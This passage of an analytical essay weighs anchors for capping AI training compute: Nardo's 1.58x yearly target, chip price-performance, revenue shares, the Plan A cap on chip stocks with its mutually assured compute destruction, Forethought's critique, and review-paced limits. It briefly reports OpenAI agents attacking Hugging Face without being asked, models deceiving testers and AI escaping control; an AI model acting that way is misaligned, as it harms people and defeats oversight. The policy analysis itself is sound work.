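The nuclear comparison shows that an unequal rule can last, but the reader's point about enforcement is stronger. A past baseline works only if some group of governments can impose it on developers that are already far above the ceiling. In the AXRP interview, Sevilla suspected that officials chose 1e26 FLOP for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI because no developer had yet trained a model with that much compute, though companies might plausibly try within a year. His guess also suggests that governments prefer a number they can introduce without opposition.

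The exchange also exposed an ambiguity in the rule about whether existing models above the ceiling may stay. Nardo writes that no model above the ceiling can "exist" in a given year, which would require OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4. But the post also describes the target as a moratorium on models *exceeding* GPT-4, and the nuclear comparison depends on existing models staying. If they stay, their owners keep a lead that no competitor may legally close for years. In 2023, this affected very few models. By the start of 2027, it could affect the roughly 30 models that Epoch expects above 1e26 FLOP, five years before the target would allow any of them.

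Another reader liked the idea of pushing GPT-4 back to 2029 but asked why the limit should then rise at a fixed exponential rate. The reader preferred a moratorium until researchers understood AI systems better, and pointed out that climate targets don't include a set amount of extra warming per decade. Nardo replied that the target would in effect be a moratorium until 2029, because GPT-4 had overshot it.

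The reply is correct but covers only the first six years. In 2029 the ceiling would pass GPT-4's training compute and keep rising, whether or not anyone understood such models better by then. With a fixed schedule, developers can plan ahead and nobody has to judge when understanding is good enough, but the limit doesn't adjust as researchers learn more.

The third dispute was about hardware overhang. One reader argued that if training runs grow no faster than computing in general, a large overhang will persist and someone could easily rush ahead of everyone else. Another answered that the target already allows slightly faster growth than Moore's law, so the overhang should slowly shrink. But the compute available to AI developers has grown much faster than Moore's law. If the computing power behind frontier runs kept growing at Epoch's estimate of 2.4x a year while permitted runs grew 1.58x,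 the gap between them would widen by half every year, from 100-fold in mid-2025 to about 800-fold in mid-2030.

Another reader was willing to accept the overhang in exchange for more time. This reader argued that the compute needed for AI that transforms society might not be far above current levels, and that stopping a few defectors from exploiting spare chips could be easier than learning to make such systems safe in a hurry. The disagreement is about how well governments could enforce the limit. If enforcement is good, the spare chips are mostly a waste of money, but if it is poor, a developer that breaks the limit could train a model hundreds of times larger than those of its law-abiding competitors.

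One commenter doubted that enforcement would work, because developers might learn to spread training across many sites. Nardo answered this objection and the one about nuclear weapons by saying that the post proposes a target and leaves the policy to others.

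## Hardware price-performance at constant spending

Nardo's 1.58x a year is close to the growth a developer would get without ever raising its budget. Chips improve, so the same money buys more computation each year. The size of a training run is a simple product:

compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

If spending grows by a factor S each year and FLOP per dollar (price-performance) grows by a factor P, compute grows by S × P. When spending stays constant, S is 1 and compute grows by P. Training runs grew this way before 2010, at about 1.5x a year. A limit set at P would let developers benefit from better chips but not from larger budgets.

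### How much computation a dollar buys

The usual measure of price-performance divides a chip's peak speed by its purchase price. An early Epoch AI study calculated this for 470 graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI training) released between 2006 and 2021. Speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or 1.33x a year. For the 26 models in the sample that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, or 1.40x a year. Epoch suspected that part of this difference came from AI labs buying better GPUs over time, and it preferred the slower figure. In its later work on the longest training runs, Epoch used 1.35x a year, with an interval of 1.25x to 1.47x.

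Epoch AI's newest estimate is higher: the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49x more performance each year since 2023 (90% interval 1.36x to 1.66x), a doubling every 1.7 years. A limit that grew at this rate for five years from the mid-2025 baseline of 5e26 FLOP would permit a run of 3.7e27 FLOP in mid-2030. At the ends of the interval, it would permit 2.3e27 or 6.3e27 FLOP.

Part of the gap between 1.35x and 1.49x comes from the method. The early study weighted every GPU model equally, regardless of sales, and measured speed on 32-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart of Epoch's 32-bit data, carries a warning that modern training mostly uses less precise numbers, which chips process faster. The new estimate covers 24 chips and weights them by sales. For each quarter, Epoch divides the total performance of all the chips sold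 by the inflation-adjusted amount that buyers spent. It measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the length of the numbers, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's measured performance.

Under a limit counted in FLOP, switching to lower-precision numbers would count as using more compute. A developer that moved its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would get about twice as many FLOP from the same number of bit-operations, so it would use up its allowance sooner without having bought better hardware.

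The new series is also short, covering twelve quarters and one change of chip generation, from Nvidia's H100 to its Blackwell chips. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell took over. A regulator using only the early data would have set a limit of 1.06x. A longer comparison gives the 1.49x figure some support. According to Epoch, Nvidia's GB300, which began shipping in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years, or 1.49x a year, though the comparison uses only two chips.

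Prices also differ between developers. Epoch prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. A rule that froze each developer's budget in dollars would let Google train much larger models than a company that buys from Nvidia. Regulators can avoid this by using price-performance only to choose the growth factor and setting every developer's limit in FLOP.

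### Rental prices in 2026

Epoch's series ends in 2025 and, except for the H100, uses a single price for each chip. It doesn't capture the 2026 chip shortage, which sharply raised the price of renting compute.

The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of rented compute every month. Its report *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) states that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI services grew so fast that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Most of the market had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips arrived.

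List prices kept rising later in the year. IntuitionLabs, a commercial site, found that Amazon's price for reserved blocks of H100 time rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026. Sarı (2026) reports in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median on-demand price of the newest generation rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The price of chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and older chips became cheaper. Part of the rise for the newest chips may be due to changes in the mix of products listed each month.

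The largest developers also paid more for compute. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) covers the company's filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss largely on $5 billion of compute secured through short-term deals at a significantly higher price than under its multiyear contracts.

Chips also became somewhat more expensive to buy. SemiAnalysis describes contract prices for some types of memory heading towards four or five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raising their prices by more than the increase in the cost of parts. No estimate of price-performance covers these months yet.

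A dollar of H100 rent bought 28% less computation in March 2026 than in October 2025, because the rent had risen and the chip was the same. A rule that froze the largest run's budget at market rents would have required the run to shrink. If regulators had instead kept a fixed factor of 1.49x, a developer renting H100s would have needed about twice its old budget to use the full allowance. It is probably sensible to base the factor on a trend over several years, because a factor that followed rents would change direction with every shortage. But under a trend-based factor, spending would be constant only on average.

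### How much of past growth came from money

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the amortised cost of a training run has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Amortised cost includes energy and only the share of the chips' useful life that the run uses. Scharre (2024), of the Center for a New American Security, gave a similar rate in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, with costs doubling about every ten months, or 2.3x a year. Epoch's 2026 figure is higher, at 3.5x a year.

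Training compute has grown 5x a year and training cost 3.5x, which implies that price-performance improved by 1.43x a year. This lies between Epoch's older and newer estimates from hardware data. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for more than three quarters of the growth in compute. Freezing spending would remove that part, which makes this anchor one of the strictest. On the same scale, a limit of 1.49x a year would allow about a quarter of the past growth, and 1.35x less than a fifth.

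Spending can't grow forever. Scharre put the limit for private companies in the tens of billions of dollars per run and assumed that cost growth would slow before reaching it, though he called the rate of slowing arbitrary. If costs grew 3.5x a year from Grok 4's $490 million, a training run would cost about $20 billion by mid-2028. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concludes that financing probably won't be the immediate obstacle.

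Once budgets stop rising, training compute will grow only as fast as hardware price-performance improves, with or without a rule. Freezing spending now would start that slower growth a few years earlier and lose the growth that rising budgets would have added in the meantime. If spending would otherwise have leveled off at $20 billion, every later run would be one-fortieth the size, and at 1.49x a year it would take more than nine years to make up the difference.

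### What "constant spending" can mean

Negotiators who agree to constant spending could have different sums in mind, such as the up-front cost of a data centre or the amortised cost of a training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. If a developer spread that cost evenly over five years and used the whole site for a three-month run, the amortised cost of the run would be about $1.9 billion, or 5% of the up-front cost.

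The table gives the factor for each meaning of "constant spending". P is the yearly growth in price-performance, L is the growth in run length, and R is the growth in the developer's revenue. The last column starts from 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025.

| What stays constant | Formula | Factor if P is 1.35x | Factor if P is 1.49x | Permitted run in mid-2030 if P is 1.49x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the run | P | 1.35x | 1.49x | 3.7e27 FLOP |
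| Purchase price of the cluster, with runs lengthening 1.4x a year | P × L | 1.9x | 2.1x | 2.0e28 FLOP |
| Share of revenue, with revenue doubling each year | P × R | 2.7x | 3.0x | 1.2e29 FLOP |
| Share of revenue, with revenue tripling each year | P × R | 4.1x | 4.5x | 8.9e29 FLOP |

Amortised cost is the strictest meaning of constant spending and the closest to the original idea, because every extra chip and every extra week of training adds to it. Negotiators would still have to specify whether the budget rises with inflation. In Epoch's data, price-performance grew 1.49x a year when adjusted for inflation and 1.45x when not.

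If the rule freezes the purchase price of the cluster (the group of chips that trains the model), a developer can still use more compute by running the same hardware for longer. This adds growth only until runs stop lengthening. If they stop at about nine months in 2027, as Epoch expects, longer runs will multiply compute by a little less than two in total, and the yearly growth factor will then drop back to P. The permitted run in mid-2030 would be about 7e27 FLOP instead of 2e28. A developer that rents its chips has no purchase price to freeze, so regulators would have to assign one.

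Limiting training spending to a constant share of revenue hardly restrains anyone at recent rates of growth. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, and 3.5x in the first eight months of 2026. Combined with a 1.49x gain in price-performance, the 2025 revenue growth would have allowed training runs to grow 7x, faster than the trend the rule is supposed to slow.

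In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 14.7 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were 4 times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The company could have spent more than three times as much as it did on compute and infrastructure that quarter without spending a larger share of its revenue on them than a year earlier.

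Revenue growth has since slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $16.8 billion for the third, which is still a growth rate of 4.4x a year. If compute keeps growing 5x a year, a revenue rule would start to limit it only once revenue grew less than about 3.4x a year.

A rule of this kind would be loosest during a boom, when developers are moving fastest. It would also depend on how companies record revenue. You and Bye note that when customers buy through a cloud company, OpenAI records only its own share of the sale, while Anthropic records the full price. A start-up without revenue could not train any models, while Google could count its advertising income.

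### Hardware progress as a minimum

Some people treat the rate of hardware progress as the lowest sensible yearly growth limit. One reader of Nardo's 2023 post explained why. Before the current boom, AI used a small, steady fraction of the world's computing, so AI compute grew only as fast as computing in general. The fraction rises during the boom, and when it levels off, AI compute will again grow at the general pace. Unless yearly spending on AI falls, the rate of hardware progress is therefore the slowest that AI compute would grow without a limit. The reader used Moore's law for this rate, which gives 1.41x a year. Epoch's data on AI chips are a better guide and currently show a somewhat higher rate.

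The argument for staying above this minimum is hardware overhang. Suppose chips improve 1.49x a year but the limit rises only 1.2x. A run at the limit costs $490 million at the start but about $170 million five years later, because hardware gets cheaper faster than the limit rises. The cost of a run at ten times the limit falls at the same rate, from $4.9 billion at the start to $1.7 billion after five years and less than $600 million after ten. By then, a single violator could use ten times as much compute as anyone obeying the limit for roughly what a lawful frontier run costs today, and many more companies and governments could afford to try. If the limit also rose 1.49x a year, a run at ten times the limit would always cost $4.9 billion.

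That protects only against cheaper hardware. Developers can still buy more chips for other purposes, such as serving customers, and those chips can also train models. According to Epoch, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 20 times the cost of Grok 4's training run, so such a company could exceed the limit about twentyfold in three months if it ignored the limit and used all its chips for training. As long as Anthropic's compute spending keeps growing 4x a year, the gap between the permitted run and the largest possible one will widen quickly, even if the limit rises as fast as hardware price-performance.

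The reader of Nardo's post who preferred policing an overhang to a rush for safety would accept this gap. That position is strongest while breaking the limit costs billions and requires a site that inspectors can find. It weakens as the price falls, because more groups can afford to break the limit and the police have to stop all of them every year. A limit far below hardware progress therefore makes most sense as a temporary measure while researchers learn to make more powerful systems safe.

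A middle course would slow growth but let the limit rise somewhat faster than chips improve, so that the gap between the largest possible run and the largest permitted one closes gradually. This works only after total spending on compute has levelled off. Suppose it has, and the largest possible run is 20 times the permitted one. If chips improve 1.49x a year, the limit would have to rise 2.0x a year to close the gap in ten years, while Nardo's 1.58x would take about 50 years. If chips improve only 1.35x a year, Nardo's figure would close the gap in 19 years. The time varies this much because it depends on the small difference between the two rates. At the top of Epoch's interval, where chips improve 1.66x a year, a limit rising 1.58x a year would never close the gap.

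More capable AI may also speed up hardware progress by helping engineers design and make better chips, which would raise the minimum. If physical or economic constraints instead slowed chip improvements, a fixed 1.49x limit would let budgets rise again.

### Prices, accounts and the level of the freeze

The anchor needs a price that the limit doesn't affect, but a strict limit might well affect chip prices. If the largest developers needed fewer chips, chip rental prices would fall, a dollar would buy more computation, and a factor tied to current prices would rise. In the longer run, chipmakers with fewer sales might invest less in new designs, and the factor would fall. The effect may be modest, since developers also use chips to serve customers, and that demand contributed heavily to the 2026 shortage. Deliberate distortion is harder to rule out, because Google and Amazon make chips largely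 for their own use and partly set the price of that compute through internal accounting.

Regulators also need to know what developers spend. Listed companies publish more than private ones, but their accounts rarely show the cost of a single training run. Anthropic's prospectus reported $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026, which covers both training models and running them for customers. When Epoch AI tried to separate research computing from other costs, it had enough data for only three developers, and for one of them, Anthropic, it relied on press reports of the company's projections. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027.

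Setting the limit in FLOP and using dollars only to calculate the factor reduces this problem, because inspectors can then check chips and running times. Someone still has to update the factor as prices change, but sales and price data like Epoch's are enough for that.

The hardest assumption to defend is that current spending is an acceptable level to freeze, since it reflects what investors happened to pay when the rule began. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, drawn from Epoch's database, shows that the most expensive run has become about ten times as costly since GPT-4 in 2023. If governments had frozen spending then, the budget would be about a tenth of what the most expensive run costs now. If they start from the frontier of September 2026 instead of mid-2025, and costs have kept rising 3.5x a year, the frozen budget will be about $2.2 billion instead of $490 million. The later start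 would give developers the equivalent of almost four extra years of growth at 1.49x a year.

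## A growth cap on the whole stock of AI chips

To keep spare chips from building up outside training runs, governments could cap the growth of the total stock of AI chips. The most detailed proposal for this is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project that most readers call Plan A. This group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo earlier wrote *AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the US and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The countries in the deal, which the plan calls the Consortium, hold back better algorithms and let most progress come from more compute, so the stock of chips grows by design.

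### The growth figures in the plan

Readers of Plan A have reported two limits, 4x a year and one doubling a year. The two apply to different things.

The Consortium countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which all sides can monitor, and let their total output of robots and compute grow at most 4x a year. The US cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* implies a world stock of about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025, so the US cap alone is about 500 times that stock.

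The doubling appears in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. According to the summary, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and nations cap growth at one doubling a year "via compute cap-and-trade". Because the cap is mentioned straight after a GDP figure, it seems to be a limit on the economy, enforced through compute permits. The two limits are compatible, because an economy can grow more slowly than its fastest-growing inputs.

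A supplement to the plan gives a third set of numbers, in which the stock of compute grows by roughly 0.7 OOM (5x) a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 0.1 to 0.3 OOM (1.26x to 2x) a year from 2034 to 2040. If production grew 4x every year, the stock would soon grow at about 4x too, since the latest year's output would make up three quarters of everything built. The early rate is slightly higher, perhaps because the cap takes effect only after the deal begins. The later rates are much lower, so from 2034 either the countries tighten the cap or something else limits compute.

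Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the plan, explains the general pace as a compromise. If AI advances too fast, it may escape control or throw society into turmoil. If it advances too slowly, the agreement may collapse, as arms treaties often have, before researchers have made AI safe, or a secret project may catch up. The limit on economic growth is meant to stop one side from outgrowing the other. If the US economy grew 150% a year and China's grew 100%, the ratio of the US economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. These reasons support a moderate pace and a common limit, but they fit 3x or 5x as well as 4x.

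Governments already use cap-and-trade to limit pollution. Regulators set a cap and issue permits up to it, and companies trade the permits. In the scenario, demand is so strong that permits, at around $200,000 per robot, become the main obstacle to expansion. Permits for all 80 million American robots would be worth $16 trillion, so companies would have an enormous interest in a looser cap.

### From the stock to a single run

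The cap says nothing directly about the size of a training run. The link is:

growth of the largest run = growth of the stock × growth of the run's share × growth of the run's length

Counting the stock in H100-equivalents already accounts for faster chips, so they don't need a separate term. If the largest run always uses the same share of the stock for the same length of time, its compute grows at the same rate as the stock.

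However, a single training run could use a much larger share of the world's AI chips. If Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours were spread over three months, the run used about 114,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of the world stock in early 2025. A developer that raised its share to 10% could train a model with ten times the compute even if nobody built another chip. Under Nardo's limit of 1.58x a year, a tenfold increase would take about five years.

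Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, while their AI labs use perhaps half of that share. The rest serves cloud customers and runs other systems, such as video recommendation. Either company could roughly double its lab's compute by reassigning chips it already owns.

Trading makes a constant share even less likely, because the developer that values a large run most can buy permits from everyone else. Regulators could limit this with a second rule. Kokotajlo's list of near-term policies, as 80,000 Hours reports it, includes making companies reserve fixed shares of their compute, such as 80% for customers and 20% for research and development. With that split, a training run could use at most a fifth of a developer's chips.

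The size of a training run in 2032 would depend heavily on its share of the capped chip stock. A three-month run on 1% of the American cap would use 50 million H100-equivalents and reach about 2.2e29 FLOP, more than 400 times Grok 4's total. A run of the same length on 10% would reach 2.2e30 FLOP. If runs kept growing 5x a year from mid-2025, they would reach the first total in spring 2029 and the second in autumn 2030.

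### How fast the stock grows now

The cap of 4x a year is well above the growth measured so far. Epoch's figure of 2.3x a year for Nvidia chips leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the whole stock may have grown somewhat faster. The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027 projected 2.25x a year for all AI chips through December 2027.

Figures for individual developers and sites are similar. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's compute stock grows about 2.2x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of the largest AI clusters had grown 2.5x a year and their power demand 2.0x, which implies that performance per watt improved 1.25x a year. If ch
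efficiency kept improving at that rate, the power demand of a stock growing 4x a year would roughly triple every year.

Growth may also slow without an agreement. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a cluster and running it. On OpenAI's current trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but these longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

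So a 4x cap adopted today would probably not restrain anyone. The cap restrains companies in the scenario because AI and robots there build factories and data centres far faster than people can. From 2030 to 2040, compute in Plan A grows about 10,000-fold, an average of 2.5x a year, which is close to the recent growth of the largest clusters. A negotiator who took a growth factor from Plan A would let hardware grow at roughly its present pace and rely on the restrictions on software to slow AI down.

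### The dry tinder objection

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, is the fullest criticism of the cap and focuses on that combination. Forethought compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds large structures out of dry wood to study it. Software progress pauses from about 2030, but compute keeps growing, by about 100x by 2033 (4.6x a year) and by about another 100x by 2040 (1.9x a year). If the deal fails, anyone who resumes the race will have far more compute than when the deal began.

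The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. For an increase in compute of C, this gives:

speed-up = 5^(log10 C), or about C^0.7

A 100x increase makes the explosion 25 times faster, and a 10,000x increase makes it about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

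The table applies the same estimate to different rates of growth in the stock. Each row covers five years with no software progress. The third column starts from 5e26 FLOP and assumes the largest run uses a constant share of the stock.

| Stock growth a year | Where the rate comes from | Largest run after five years | Intelligence explosion after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26x | Plan A from 2034, low end | 1.6e27 FLOP | 2.2 times faster |
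| 1.58x | Plan A from 2034, midpoint | 5e27 FLOP | 5 times faster |
| 2x | Plan A from 2034, high end | 1.6e28 FLOP | 11 times faster |
| 2.3x | Recent growth in Nvidia chips | 3.2e28 FLOP | 18 times faster |
| 4x | Plan A's cap on production | 5.1e29 FLOP | about 130 times faster |
| 5x | Plan A, 2030 to 2033 | 1.6e30 FLOP | about 280 times faster |

These numbers come from extending one rule of thumb over several orders of magnitude of compute. If ten times the compute made an explosion only three times faster, the speed-up would be 9x in 2033 and 81x in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would still take less than a week in 2040, so the objection doesn't depend on the exact estimate.

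Forethought adds that banned algorithms accumulate as well. Companies in the plan may research new algorithms but must publish them, and the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the banned ones at once. The number of companies and countries with enough compute for a fast explosion also rises through the 2030s. Each could hope to reach superintelligence in secret within a week and would have to fear that another was about to try.

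How much this matters depends on the danger of doing nothing. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the extra chips could create a new danger.

One reviewer of the plan doubts that speed is the main source of risk. The reviewer argues that researchers would know more about making AI safe in 2040 than in 2030, which would lower the risk, and that neither people nor AI systems would necessarily run an explosion at the highest possible speed. This objection is fair if the delay produces real progress in safety. It is weaker if a government breaks the deal to win a race, because that government would have a strong reason to go as fast as possible.

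### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A anticipates this problem. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the deal fell apart, the race would resume with one or even two orders of magnitude more compute. The plan therefore makes the growth reversible, so that a breakdown destroys the chips built since the deal and returns both countries to roughly where they started. The plan calls this mechanism mutually assured compute destruction, and thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* also points to it as the plan's reply to the worry.

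Under the deal, the US builds nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages. China builds in Canada, and its chips depend on messages from the US. If one country breaks the deal, the other stops the messages and destroys the data centres, which it can do without attacking its rival's territory. Each country also keeps some chips in "cold storage", beyond the other's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal.

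Forethought sees three weak points:

- **Detection.** If inspectors need several days to notice a violation, the explosion may already be over, or the violator may have copied its models and methods elsewhere. Millions of expert-level AI systems could also help a country find holes in the monitoring.
- **Speed of destruction.** A violator could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. With a third power, no country could act alone. If Europe placed some of its data centres within China's reach and others within America's, the US would have to trust China to destroy its part.
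- **Willingness.** If the US cheated, China would have to choose between destroying both countries' data centres and joining the race. Destruction has a certain and enormous economic cost, and the US might already have moved its models to safety.

Forethought worries most about whether the injured side would be willing to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence discourages each side from attacking first, but this scheme works only if the injured side is ready to attack and accept the same damage in return. The destruction would also weaken China relative to the US. In the plan's 2040 split, the US holds 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Compute in cold storage follows the pre-deal split of 80% and 8%, so the destruction would increase the US advantage from about two to one to ten to one. Chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, would also have to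 be destroyed, or the violator could quickly rebuild.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, adds that the trigger is unclear. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but nothing comparable can detect the start of an intelligence explosion, and experts would disagree about the signs. A country that depended less on AI chips than its rival might destroy both countries' chips to gain an advantage.

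Forethought suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could wipe out much of both economies. Governments would also have to trust AI systems with that power while researchers were still learning how to make them trustworthy.

Forethought's alternative is to ban new AI chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. The growth factor for the stock would then be about 1. Forethought concedes that growth through compute is probably safer in one important way, because a very large model can reason in text that people can read, while a smaller one may need to reason in internal codes that they can't. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. But governments can loosen a ban later, whereas reversing growth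 would require them to destroy valuable data centres. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall but leans towards starting with the ban. In the comments under the announcement, one person who had worked on Plan A also proposed heavy restrictions on the supply of compute and guessed that they could gain 15 to 30 years.

### Finding nearly every chip

Any cap on the stock requires governments to know where the chips are. For new chips this is fairly easy, because few companies make them, and inspectors would check that the factories ship only to licensed customers. To find existing chips, the plan relies on the size and power use of large data centres and on chipmakers' sales records. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's estimate that this would locate 98.5% of them. The US and China would then move the chips into licensed data centres that both could inspect. 80,000 Hours puts the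 cost of the first monitoring equipment at less than $10 billion, and says monitoring might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Hidden chips matter less as the legal stock grows. If secret projects held 1.5% of all compute at the start and could not add any, they would hold about 0.015% after the legal stock had grown 100-fold. By the paper's calculation, a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Under a freeze, the secret share would stay at 1.5%. This advantage of growth counts for little if a government openly breaks the deal with its legal chips.

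The chips counted in the stock would also change over time. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the authors would leave consumer devices alone at first. If production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, governments might have to issue permits for those chips too or require designs that can't train AI.

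The same monitoring could show governments what people do with AI. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan allows only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that keep no record of users' requests. Another 100 million would come with a weaker privacy guarantee, and up to 100 billion with none. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

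### A number that governments have to negotiate

The cap on the stock starts from what the US and China agree on, whereas the other anchors start from something analysts can measure or calculate, such as past growth or chip prices. The reviewer who questioned the importance of speed sees no natural point of agreement for robots, where China leads. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead, and the US would object to caps based on what each country already has.

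With AI chips, the positions are reversed. A cap based on existing holdings would preserve America's ten-to-one lead, and a limit per person would favour China. Even agreeing on a single world growth factor would not settle this dispute. If total compute grew 10,000-fold over ten years while the split moved from the pre-deal shares to the plan's 2040 shares, American compute would grow 2.3x a year and Chinese compute 2.8x. Forethought counts the shift in shares as a further risk, because China would be in a much stronger position if the deal then failed and nobody destroyed the chips.

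*Is it Actually a Deal?* also criticises the plan for having no procedure to settle such disputes. In one scene, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other until they agree to ban a training method. The critic argues that neither government would expose its economy to destruction without knowing how the two would resolve disagreements short of that. The author who replied on privacy also defended the lack of a set procedure, saying that transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments handled each case as it came. He was open to suggestions for a better procedure.

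Domestic politics would push the cap up. In the plan, the US government pays every citizen a dividend that is tied to compute production and rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Once most people live on that payment, a president who agreed to a lower cap would cut almost every voter's income.

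## The pace of safety research

A limit could also be tied to the pace of safety research. Developers could then scale up training only as fast as safety researchers could test the resulting models and correct the faults they found. Unlike the anchors so far, which come from trends, prices and negotiations, this one would depend on how well researchers understand the models that the limit would permit.

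In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His first reason is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research itself, at Anthropic and elsewhere. His second is that in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

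Amodei doesn't propose a yearly growth factor for compute. Two simple formulas could give one, but they are illustrative, and no company or government has adopted either.

### Steps between reviews

Suppose a developer must pass a safety review each time its largest run has grown by a factor of s, and reviewers can complete n reviews a year. The permitted growth is then:

g = s^n

If each step takes m months, the number of steps per year, n, is 12 / m. A 4x step every 18 months gives about 2.5x a year, and a 2x step every year gives 2x. The table shows the yearly factor for other combinations.

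| Time for each step | 2x step | 4x step | 6x step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16x | 256x | 1,296x |
| 6 months | 4x | 16x | 36x |
| 12 months | 2x | 4x | 6x |
| 18 months | 1.6x | 2.5x | 3.3x |
| 24 months | 1.4x | 2x | 2.4x |

The step sizes come from the first safety frameworks of three companies. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every 4x increase in effective compute. OpenAI chose 2x that December, and Google DeepMind aimed for 6x in May 2024. The companies meant these as intervals between tests and didn't promise to spend a minimum time on each step. A developer whose runs grew 5x a year would pass a 4x step about every ten months, run its tests and continue scaling.

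Those numbers are now mostly of historical interest. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the 4x figure only as one sign that a model differed enough from its predecessor to need a full assessment. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy around published risk reports. The blogger thezvi values such reports because they often contain facts that embarrass the companies, but doubts that a legal duty to publish them would restrain a company that wanted to game it. The blogger points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's AI safety law and keeps a separate policy.

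The old steps also counted effective compute. Better algorithms would account for part of each step, so the matching growth in raw FLOP would be lower than the table shows.

### How long a review takes

Recent reviews have taken months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software engineer on Tech Trenches, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. That is 85 days from start to publication, or just over four reviews a year. METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving, so the 85 days are only a rough guide to how long clearing a new model takes. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model for about four months, from February to June 2026.

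At these speeds the formula hardly limits growth. If each step takes four months, 2x steps allow growth of 8x a year and 4x steps allow 64x. To hold growth to 2.24x a year, half the historical trend on a logarithmic scale, each 2x step would have to take about ten months and each 4x step about 21 months.

A rule based on reviews therefore has to assume that research takes much longer than testing. Testers may find within a few weeks that a model deceives them, but researchers then have to work out why and how to prevent it, and nobody can predict how long that will take. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). He doesn't say how much of an increase in compute that work would make safe, so his estimate doesn't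 determine how large each increase should be or how much time to allow for it.

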